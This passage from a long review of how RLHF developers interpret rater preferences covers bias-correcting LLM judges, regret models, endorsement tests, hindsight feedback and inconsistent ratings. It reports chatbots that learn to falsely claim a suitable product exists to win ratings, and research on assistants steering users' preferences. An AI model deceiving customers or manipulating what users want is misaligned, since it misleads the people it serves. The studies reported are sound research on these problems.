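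Other fixed values of β did no better, because three biased choices outweigh one correct choice at any fixed β above zero. If β varies, the correct choice can outweigh the other three. For example, if the judge gives every biased choice a D of 0.5 and every correct one a D of 0.3, the three biased choices have a combined weight of 0.14, against 0.95 for the correct one. The method's score fell from 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels to 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

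Its success depends on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores ran backwards, and reversed those scores.

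Every test item had a known correct answer, or one that the dataset's own measure rated least biased. Horter and colleagues needed those answers to build the pairs, correct the judge, choose k and θ, and grade the result. Relying on them is reasonable for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the correct answer, but most matters of taste have no such answer. If raters disagree about which of two condolence letters is kinder, or how blunt a book review should be, a developer can't check whether the judge tends to score worse answers higher, or whether the trained model has improved.

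### Judging decisions by what was possible

Raters can also depart from the usual formula without being biased at all. When a system acts over many steps, as a robot or a game-playing program does, raters often compare two short stretches of its behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of the best available behaviour. They call the shortfall regret. Where actions have predictable results, it is

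regret = best total available at the start − (rewards collected + best total available at the end)

and the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and a vehicle starts five steps from its destination, so the best total available is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the destination and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, so a developer who assumes that people compare sums would expect raters to be indifferent, but hardly any would be.

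A sum of rewards can even favour the worse driver. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far. Where luck plays a part, their full definition compares decisions before the outcome is settled, so buying a bad lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

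To test the idea, they taught people a delivery game in which each move had a stated value in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the choices modestly better than summed reward did. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for summed reward and 50% (0.69) for guessing. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few choices to learn from.

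If choices are read as comparisons of summed reward, the learned reward function can favour the wrong behaviour. In the vehicle example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change how any two clips of the same length compare, so the raters' choices give no reason to reject the new rewards. But each step now has a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the best plan is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model avoids this problem. Given unlimited choices made according to regret, any reward function that fits them best has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes that raters can recognise the best available behaviour, which is hard in a field they don't know well.

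Developers have nevertheless had good results with summed reward, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. If people judge by regret and a developer fits summed reward to their choices, the score learned for each action is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any situation scores 0 and the rest score less, so a system that maximises the total score will still pick the best actions. But if learning errors make the scores around a loop of actions total more than 0, the system can keep raising its total by repeating the loop for as long as it is allowed to. Standard chatbot training usually treats one answer as a single step, and in that case assuming regret and assuming summed reward lead to the same method. The choice between them matters more for long conversations and for systems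 that carry out extended tasks.

A rater who prefers the car that escapes the crash is judging the driving, while the developer's summed-reward model assumes that she is adding up what has happened so far. She hasn't made a mistake, and she doesn't value anything that the model leaves out, since she dislikes scrapes and crashes just as much whichever way she judges. To learn what she values, the developer has to model this habit correctly, but doesn't need to correct her judgement or treat the habit as a separate preference.

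### Changing the raters instead

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by getting raters to behave as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first displayed either the total reward or the regret of each clip next to it. They didn't tell people to use the number, but people's choices moved significantly towards those it would predict. A real developer couldn't do this, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn.

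They then taught people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training changed choices as intended. People trained to use summed reward followed that model more closely, yet a reward function learned from their choices performed worse than one learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to summed reward itself, which leaves too many reward functions compatible with the data. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game judged a different game about a spaceship. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculations had tired people.

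The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, though there were only nine people in each group. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to promote a third model, based on where each path led, significantly moved choices towards the regret model instead.

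Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their rewards, not the rewards themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the experimenters told everyone what each move was worth. But raters who judge a chatbot's political or medical answers bring their own values. If training changes their choices, a developer can't check whether their values stayed the same, because it has no independent record of them.

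Raters' choices also depend on what they think the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car arrives, the long road 6, and a fall −100. If the car falls 1% of the time, the short road is worth 8.9 on average, so it is the better choice. At 5% it is worth 4.5, and the long road is better. Two raters with the same values will therefore disagree if one thinks the risk is 1% and the other thinks it is 5%. To account for this, Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible behaviour in the regret model with the behaviour the rater expects from the system after training.

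One simulation used labels from simulated raters to train an agent that acted at random some of the time. The raters assumed various amounts of randomness, and those whose assumption was correct generally produced the best results. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels based on the correct assumption gave an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect control. But when the agent acted at random only 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced better results than raters who assumed the correct amount of randomness.

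They also showed people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed. The participants then compared pairs of other clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant, with 46 people in each group. However, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

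Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters videos of how the system currently behaves before asking for their judgements. Since these videos can change people's choices, a developer could also use them to get the labels it wants. To guard against this, they say the videos must be representative and include the system's failures. This kind of correction is easier to defend than most because it gives raters accurate information and leaves the judgement to them.

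### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues' method keeps the rater's recorded choice but gives it less weight, without telling her. They acknowledge that letting a language model decide what someone really prefers, against their explicit feedback, risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people use mental shortcuts to save time and effort, that a language model doesn't need to do this, and that users may accept the model's advice with little questioning.

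Part of this reply is strong, because a developer who leaves biased choices alone isn't being neutral. In the experiment with a fixed β, 75% of the labels favored the biased answer, and the trained model then gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, so ordinary training made a common error nearly universal. The reply also works well for the Linda problem, where people concede the mistake once they see it.

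Loss aversion is a harder case for the view that biases are errors. Horter and colleagues list it among the biases that may affect raters, and it has as much experimental support as almost any finding in psychology. But evidence that people are loss averse does not establish that loss aversion is a mistake.

Suppose three of four raters prefer an answer that advises against the earlier bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A judge that treats their choices as possible loss aversion might give them a D of 0.5 and the fourth rater's choice a D of 0.3. With the settings from the larger dataset, the fourth rater's choice then outweighs the other three by almost seven to one, and the system learns to recommend the bet. The same arithmetic lets a correct minority prevail in the Linda problem, but here it overrules most of the raters on how much they mind losing their own money.

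The formula lowers the weight of any choice that the judge scores highly, whatever the reason for the score, so the method also doesn't enforce the promise to intervene only where the experimental evidence is strong. To keep that promise, a developer would have to decide which biases the judge may look for and justify including each one.

A better defence would need evidence from the people whose choices are being corrected. Evans and colleagues can call smoking a departure from what the smoker values because the smoker wants to quit and regrets smoking. Horter and colleagues could look for similar evidence by showing human raters the choices that the judge had flagged, explaining the suspected bias, and asking whether they wanted to change their answers. Their experiment used simulated raters, so it could not provide this evidence.

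## The view that people's considered judgement should decide

The third view counts a tendency as a preference if the person keeps it after seeing what it does, and as an error if they would correct it. The same tendency can therefore be an error in one rater and a preference in another. If a rater learns that a bias may have influenced her choice, thinks it over and stands by the choice, the developer has a good reason not to correct it.

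This endorsement test goes back to a dispute in decision theory. In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage choices much like the following, in which you draw one of 100 lottery tickets. In the first problem, you can take $1 million whichever ticket you draw, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the other 89. Many people take the sure million. In the second problem, those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option and everything else stays the same. Many people now prefer the gamble. Under the independence axiom of standard decision theory, this change shouldn't affect the choice, because in each problem both options pay the same on those 89 tickets.

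Savage broke the axiom too, but on reflection he reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais still thought the original choices were reasonable. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) turns Savage's remark into a definition, under which breaking an axiom is a mistake if the person would stop doing it once they understood the axiom and what their choices implied.

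Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) argue in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that such revisions should carry weight because reconsidered choices are closer to the ones a person would make after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They note that philosophers often treat those idealised choices as relevant to a person's well-being, but admit that no experiment fully reaches the ideal conditions and that getting closer to them may not always help.

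### Experiments on revised choices

Slovic and Tversky ran an experiment on the dispute in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problems, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their minds, and violating Savage's axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money was hypothetical.

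In a second experiment, people read arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, but in the Allais problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling, and it is unclear whether the ratings or the choices show what people endorsed.

Nielsen and Rehbeck presented six axioms to 110 people, mostly students, before giving them any choices to make. They described each axiom as a rule that could choose on the person's behalf. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, the rule would pick A over C for them. They also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick C over A in the same case. People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

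The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to show people breaking the axioms. Accepting an axiom didn't make them more likely to follow it. Finally, they saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices. They could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or leave the conflict alone. Some of the choices paid out real money. A shorter online version with 500 people covered only the independence axiom and its opposite. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which people chose each option.

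| Rule | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Opposites of the axioms | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

When people resolved a conflict with one of the six axioms, they sided with the axiom nearly four times out of five. When the conflict was with a rule that stated the opposite of an axiom, they usually dropped the rule. One axiom requires a person who picks an option from a set of three to pick it again when one of the other two is missing. People changed their choices to fit that axiom in 78% of conflicts, but they did so in only 34% of conflicts with independence, the axiom Savage and Allais had argued about.

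Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without ever stating the axioms to them. They presented the same choice in several ways. One version might show a gamble in two stages, and another only its overall probabilities. If a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the exercise.

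The returning students revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs towards consistency. They changed only 1.9% of the pairs the experimenters showed them that already agreed, so the question alone did not make them revise. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the cases where they were possible. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

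One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students' choices at a later stage depended on whether they had passed up a safe option that was no longer available. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people use a reference point, comparing what they get with what they could have had. That would be an element of prospect theory that survives reflection. But the model they tested predicts that passing up the safe option makes people bolder, and about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

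People who leave a conflict unresolved don't necessarily endorse it. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people why they had done so, 57% of the answers were that the two situations really were different, which amounts to rejecting the axiom. Another 25% were that some of the options were equally good. Fatigue also matters. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A developer who counts every unrevised choice as a preference will therefore include some choices that reflect indifference or fatigue.

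### Feedback in hindsight

Raters usually judge a chatbot's advice before anyone has acted on it. This rewards a chatbot for raising expectations. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a chatbot that falsely claims to have found one will get a better rating than one that admits there are none. The customer will correct the rating after unpacking the television, but the developer will already have collected the feedback.

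Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the judgement until after the outcome has been simulated. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next. The customer then says which of two conversations was better. The chatbot's claims don't affect whether the product meets the customer's needs, so exaggerating no longer improves its rating. To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues used a language model as the customer instead of human raters.

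They scored each decision −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A chatbot trained with PPO on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' decisions averaged −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the decision score to 0.18.

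Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways, this time with DPO. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers had learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

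The experimenters had told people what to look for, so a television without 8K was plainly a bad purchase. Hindsight is less useful for judging a rater's own habits. With hindsight she can learn that a confident answer was false, but not that she preferred an answer because it came first.

Hindsight feedback can mislead when the advice concerns a gamble. Suppose a chatbot recommends the earlier bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and each rater sees one simulated outcome. Half of them will see a loss and may blame the advice, even if it was good. Averaging over many raters removes the effect of luck, but the average still reflects loss aversion. If ratings follow the median values from 1992, the loss outweighs the win and the average rating is negative. Hindsight feedback would then teach the chatbot to advise against the bet. Defenders of the third view could accept that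 result if the raters stood by their ratings after seeing how they produced the average.

### Preferences about preferences

A developer could ask people what they want their preferences to depend on, instead of waiting for them to revise particular choices. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave such preferences about preferences a central role in his 2019 research agenda for combining a person's many preferences into a single utility function.

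Armstrong also compared anchoring with taste. In anchoring, a number someone has just heard influences the price they are willing to pay. Suppose one person bids $2 for a bar of chocolate after hearing the number 10 and $3 after hearing 90, while another bids $2 for a plain bar and $3 for one with nuts. In both cases, a change in circumstances raises the bid by a dollar, and the mathematical form is the same. But most people would not want a random number to affect what they pay, while they are happy for nuts to do so. Their preferences about their preferences therefore make the first influence a bias and the second a taste.

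A practical advantage of this approach is that one general answer can cover thousands of choices. The rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment work similarly, since accepting one means wanting all your choices of a certain kind to follow it. But their participants broke rules they had accepted, and in 13% of the conflicts they kept their choices and gave up the rule. General wishes can also be mistaken. Someone may want to prefer difficult novels because their friends do, but be better served by a recommendation for the thrillers they enjoy. A developer who uses preferences about preferences still has to decide what to do when they conflict with ordinary preferences.

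### Two cases

Suppose a rater prefers whichever of two answers she sees first. The developer can show her the pair again in the opposite order and, if her choice flips, show her both choices. She is unlikely to defend the order as a reason for her choice, so its influence counts as an error under the endorsement test. This doesn't establish which answer is better. She may pick one after another look, or decide that they are equally good, in which case the developer should record a tie.

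Randomising the order is cheaper, and it stops either answer from benefiting systematically. But it doesn't restore the original strength of the preference. Suppose one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, and coming first adds 1 to either. With β at 1, raters pick the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. With random order, that averages 69%, compared with 73% if order had no effect.

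The test gives less consistent results for raters who prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $210 or nothing. The gamble is worth $105 on average, so taking it a hundred times yields $500 more on average than always taking the sure money. If a rater changes her mind on hearing this, the test counts her original choice as an error. But she may also learn that the hundred gambles would still leave her with less about three times in ten, and decide that she prefers the sure money. Her caution then counts as a preference, and an assistant should respect it.

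Benjamin and colleagues' results suggest that many people would remain about as cautious as before. Students' revisions leaned slightly towards riskier options, but a statistical model that separated random error from attitudes to risk found no clear change in average risk aversion. The variance of the random error, meanwhile, fell by about 70%. Reflection seems to have made the students more consistent without making them want more risk. Their hypothetical choices all involved income in retirement, so they don't show how people would reconsider small losses. (Whether loss aversion is a mistake is a separate question.)

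### How reliable is reflection?

The way experimenters ask people to reflect can affect what those people conclude. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes showing people their violations of axioms they have endorsed in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from confronting people directly, as Slovic and Tversky did. For the independence axiom, people in the first approach changed their choices twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while the second approach led to few revisions. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Eli, who taught participants the axiom, a rule based on Allais's reasoning and a third rule. Among those who understood all three, the largest group still chose as Allais would expect.

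Asking people to write down their reasons is another way to make them reflect. Benjamin and colleagues report that this reduced or removed the effect of wording in some experiments. But writing down reasons can also make people worse at decisions that depend on feeling. A rater who has to justify her choice between two condolence letters may pick the one that is easier to defend over the one that would comfort her.

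A defender of the third view can reply that different methods often give the same result. People tend to give up circular preferences whether experimenters show them the axiom or only their choices, so a developer has good grounds for treating these preferences as errors. When the methods give different results, as they do for the independence axiom, the evidence doesn't justify overruling the rater.

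Participants may also defer to the experimenter. The opposite rules were a good check on this, and in the laboratory people treated them differently from the axioms overall. But online, people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck point to noisier answers online and note that the laboratory results for these two rules were already more alike than for most pairs. Whatever the explanation, the online revisions are poor evidence that people endorse independence.

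Online participants also took a test of reflection, made up of questions with tempting wrong answers, and those with above-average scores sided with the independence axiom less often. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 27% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 30%. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% and dropped the axiom in 17%. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, but defenders of Savage's view would have hoped for the opposite pattern.

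In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, students attributed only about 1% of their revisions to choosing what the experimenters wanted, but people don't always notice or admit such motives. The comparison with pairs of choices that already agreed only partly rules this motive out, because a student who reads "you chose one over the other, but in another question you chose the reverse" may take it as a hint that something is wrong.

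Reflection also takes far longer than ordinary rating. The students who returned had spent about an hour on average in their first session making and reconsidering 37 choices, including time for training and psychological tests. An extra minute for each of 100,000 comparisons would add almost 1,700 hours of work, and tired raters would leave more conflicts unresolved. A developer could instead ask a small sample of raters to reflect, find out which influences they reject, and correct for those in the remaining data. This would combine the third view with the second, because raters would decide what counts as an error and a model would apply their decisions. It would work better for the influence of answer order, which hardly anyone would defend, than for attitudes to risk, where one rater's considered judgement is a poor guide to another's.

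An AI system could make reflection easier by explaining the consequences of a choice and asking questions, but it could also steer the person towards a particular answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single fixed reward function, whereas in this framework a person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can influence the change. The person can therefore value the same event differently before and after the change.

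Suppose a user values a cautious investment plan at 7 and a bold one at 4. After a long conversation with an assistant about missed opportunities, she values the cautious plan at 5 and the bold one at 8, and chooses the bold one. The assistant has raised her result from 5 to 8 by her new values but lowered it from 7 to 4 by her old ones. She would endorse her choice if asked, so the endorsement test doesn't show whether the assistant informed her or talked her into it.

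The paper argues that existing training methods can reward questionable influence of this kind. It also compares eight ways to define alignment when preferences can change, and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping the system being trained out of the user's reflection, much as Liang and colleagues keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulated outcome. The developer can also give the user facts and arguments on both sides, and ask her beforehand what kind of help she would accept. These precautions guard against deliberate steering, but even neutral questions can change what people want. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices, 46% of the answers were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% were that answering all the questions had changed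 what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsing the axiom, reasoning that deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. But a student who had no settled preference before the questions began could also give the second answer.

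## The view that there is often no settled preference to recover

On the fourth view, people often have no settled preference before they are asked. A student who says that answering questions changed what she wanted may be an example. The other three views look for something that already exists: the value a rater perceives, the aims behind her errors, or the judgement she would reach on reflection. But if she forms her preference while answering, from whatever stands out at that moment, there may be no earlier preference for a bias to distort.

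### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced with pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students felt as strongly about the choices they reversed as about the ones they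 didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

Random error around a single ranking can't explain why people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a share p of the choices come from people who truly prefer the safe bet, and people sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing. To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. It comes closest when p is one half, where the model predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. The Bradley-Terry model would have the same problem fitting these answers.

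Reversals persisted when 14 other students played for money and made every decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. When their final choice was the safe bet, they still set a higher selling price on the long shot 56% of the time. The experimenters then pressed 11 of them to remove the inconsistency, and nine changed at least one answer. In one interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, a student sees at once that his answers would let someone take 149 points from him in every round of trades. Yet he can't find a ranking of the bets to go back to, because he doesn't think a lower price for the long shot would be right, or that he would be happier playing it.

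Economists tried hard to make preference reversals disappear. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes how David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address 13 possible objections and still found reversals. Other researchers eliminated the effect in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have discovered a preference they already had or learned to form a consistent one, but a rater who judges each pair of answers once gets no such training.

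### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic opens with a comparison that Tversky and Thaler drew from baseball. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A designer who corrects for biases treats raters like the first umpire, who may misperceive a pitch that is already a ball or a strike. Slovic thinks the third umpire best matches the research on preferences.

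People's answers still follow a pattern. According to Slovic, a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone setting a price in dollars starts from the dollars they could win and adjusts downwards too little, while someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. When the experimenters replaced some of the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also appears when there is no risk. In another experiment, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher immediate price on the $2,500.

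Developers also collect feedback in more than one form, such as comparisons for DPO and verdicts on single answers for KTO. If raters attend to different features in the two tasks, the same people could produce datasets that imply different rankings of the same answers, with no mistakes in either. The experiments used bets and payments, though, so they don't show how often this happens with text.

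Some answers, called non-attitudes, may not reflect even a momentary preference. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several political issues people's answers at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer almost at random. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that offering an "I don't know" option changes survey results dramatically. A person with a non-attitude has no considerations to weigh, unlike someone with a constructed preference, who weighs things that matter to her even if she might weigh them differently tomorrow.

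### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use these findings to make a philosophical objection to a common approach in economics, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that economists who take this approach imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists use psychology to explain the shell, but they assume that the agent inside is rational without offering any psychology of it.

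One of their examples is an experiment on loss aversion. Experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. A designer who wanted to subtract loss aversion would presumably settle on $3.12, since only the sellers thought of the mug as something to lose. Infante and colleagues agree that the difference seems irrational, but they point out that this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

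The usual answer is that people's true preferences are the ones they would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. With all of these, a student might realise that selling and choosing are equivalent and that she should value the mug equally in both cases, but she would still have to decide what that value is.

The same challenge applies to Evans and colleagues' program, which gives Alice fixed values for the cafe and the donut and treats her impatience as something that keeps her from acting on them. A critic could ask why her ranking at the start of the walk is truer than her ranking at the donut store's door. We can answer that question for the smoker because of his regret, but Alice's route doesn't show whether she regrets her choice.

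Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product on complicated tariffs, customers often fail to find the cheapest, and nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs independently of what the customer thinks, but a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar has no such ranking.

Some philosophers think the reconstruction can do without an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. A designer could then ask which coherent set of preferences suits the person, without claiming that a hidden part of her already holds it. This makes the approach more psychologically plausible, but coherence doesn't determine the price of the mug. A student who said $7.12 both times would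 be as coherent as one who said $3.12 both times, so the designer would need a further reason to pick either price.

### Counting only choices that never reverse

A more cautious approach relies on choices only where they agree. *Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) says roughly that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that this approach respects choice directly and avoids assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. It therefore doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent.

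Suppose a rater judges three answers to a patient's question. One recommends surgery, one recommends radiotherapy and one refuses to help. If the prompt gives surgery a 90% survival rate, she picks surgery over radiotherapy. If it gives surgery a 10% mortality rate, she picks radiotherapy over surgery. She never picks the refusal when there is another option, so surgery and radiotherapy both unambiguously beat it. But her choice between the two treatments depends on the wording, so the rule doesn't rank them. The developer learns that the chatbot should help, but not which treatment it should recommend.

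A reward model still gives both answers a score. If the developer trains it only on the unambiguous comparisons, it will learn to score both treatments above the refusal. No rater has decided how large the gap between the treatments should be, so it will depend on how the network generalises from other data.

If the rater chose surgery under 99 wordings but reversed her choice under one other, the rule would not rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion is "not universally discerning" and say that it allows for principled refinements. They also show that no criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling choice. A developer who wants more guidance therefore has to discard some of the rater's choices, perhaps those made under a misleading wording, and decide what counts as misleading. The rule also doesn't filter out consistent biases. If a rater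 turned down the bet on winning $200 or losing $100 under every wording, her loss aversion would count as fully as any other preference.

### Inconsistent answers in rating data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets used in research on human feedback. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four kinds and suggested how developers should handle each.

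| Kind of response | Example | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
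| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 2% | Train on it and allow for differences between raters |

How to handle inconsistent ratings depends on why they are inconsistent. Someone who rates the same polite greeting 10, 50 and 100 has probably expressed nothing worth learning. The rater who gave the neutral reply 87 and then 54 may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both judgments are reasonable, so each score carries some information about what she cares about.

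The percentages cover only these 44 inconsistent cases, so 57% is not the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks. This split largely follows from their use of content as a criterion. Only four cases concerned contested values, where they think these problems matter most. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

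The rate of such inconsistency also depends on how it is counted. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of similar items in PRISM. They report that the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in one analysis and in 55% of 43,933 pairs in another.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters' scores on three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

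Averaging over raters would remove some of these effects but not others. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not close that gap, because the wording moved scores in one direction. But the raters may have been responding to a real difference. One request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power output, which could sound more like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper concedes that any difference in wording could arguably matter.

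### What happens when developers drop inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters change what a dataset teaches about harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a theme / variance expected for the same number of her scores picked at random

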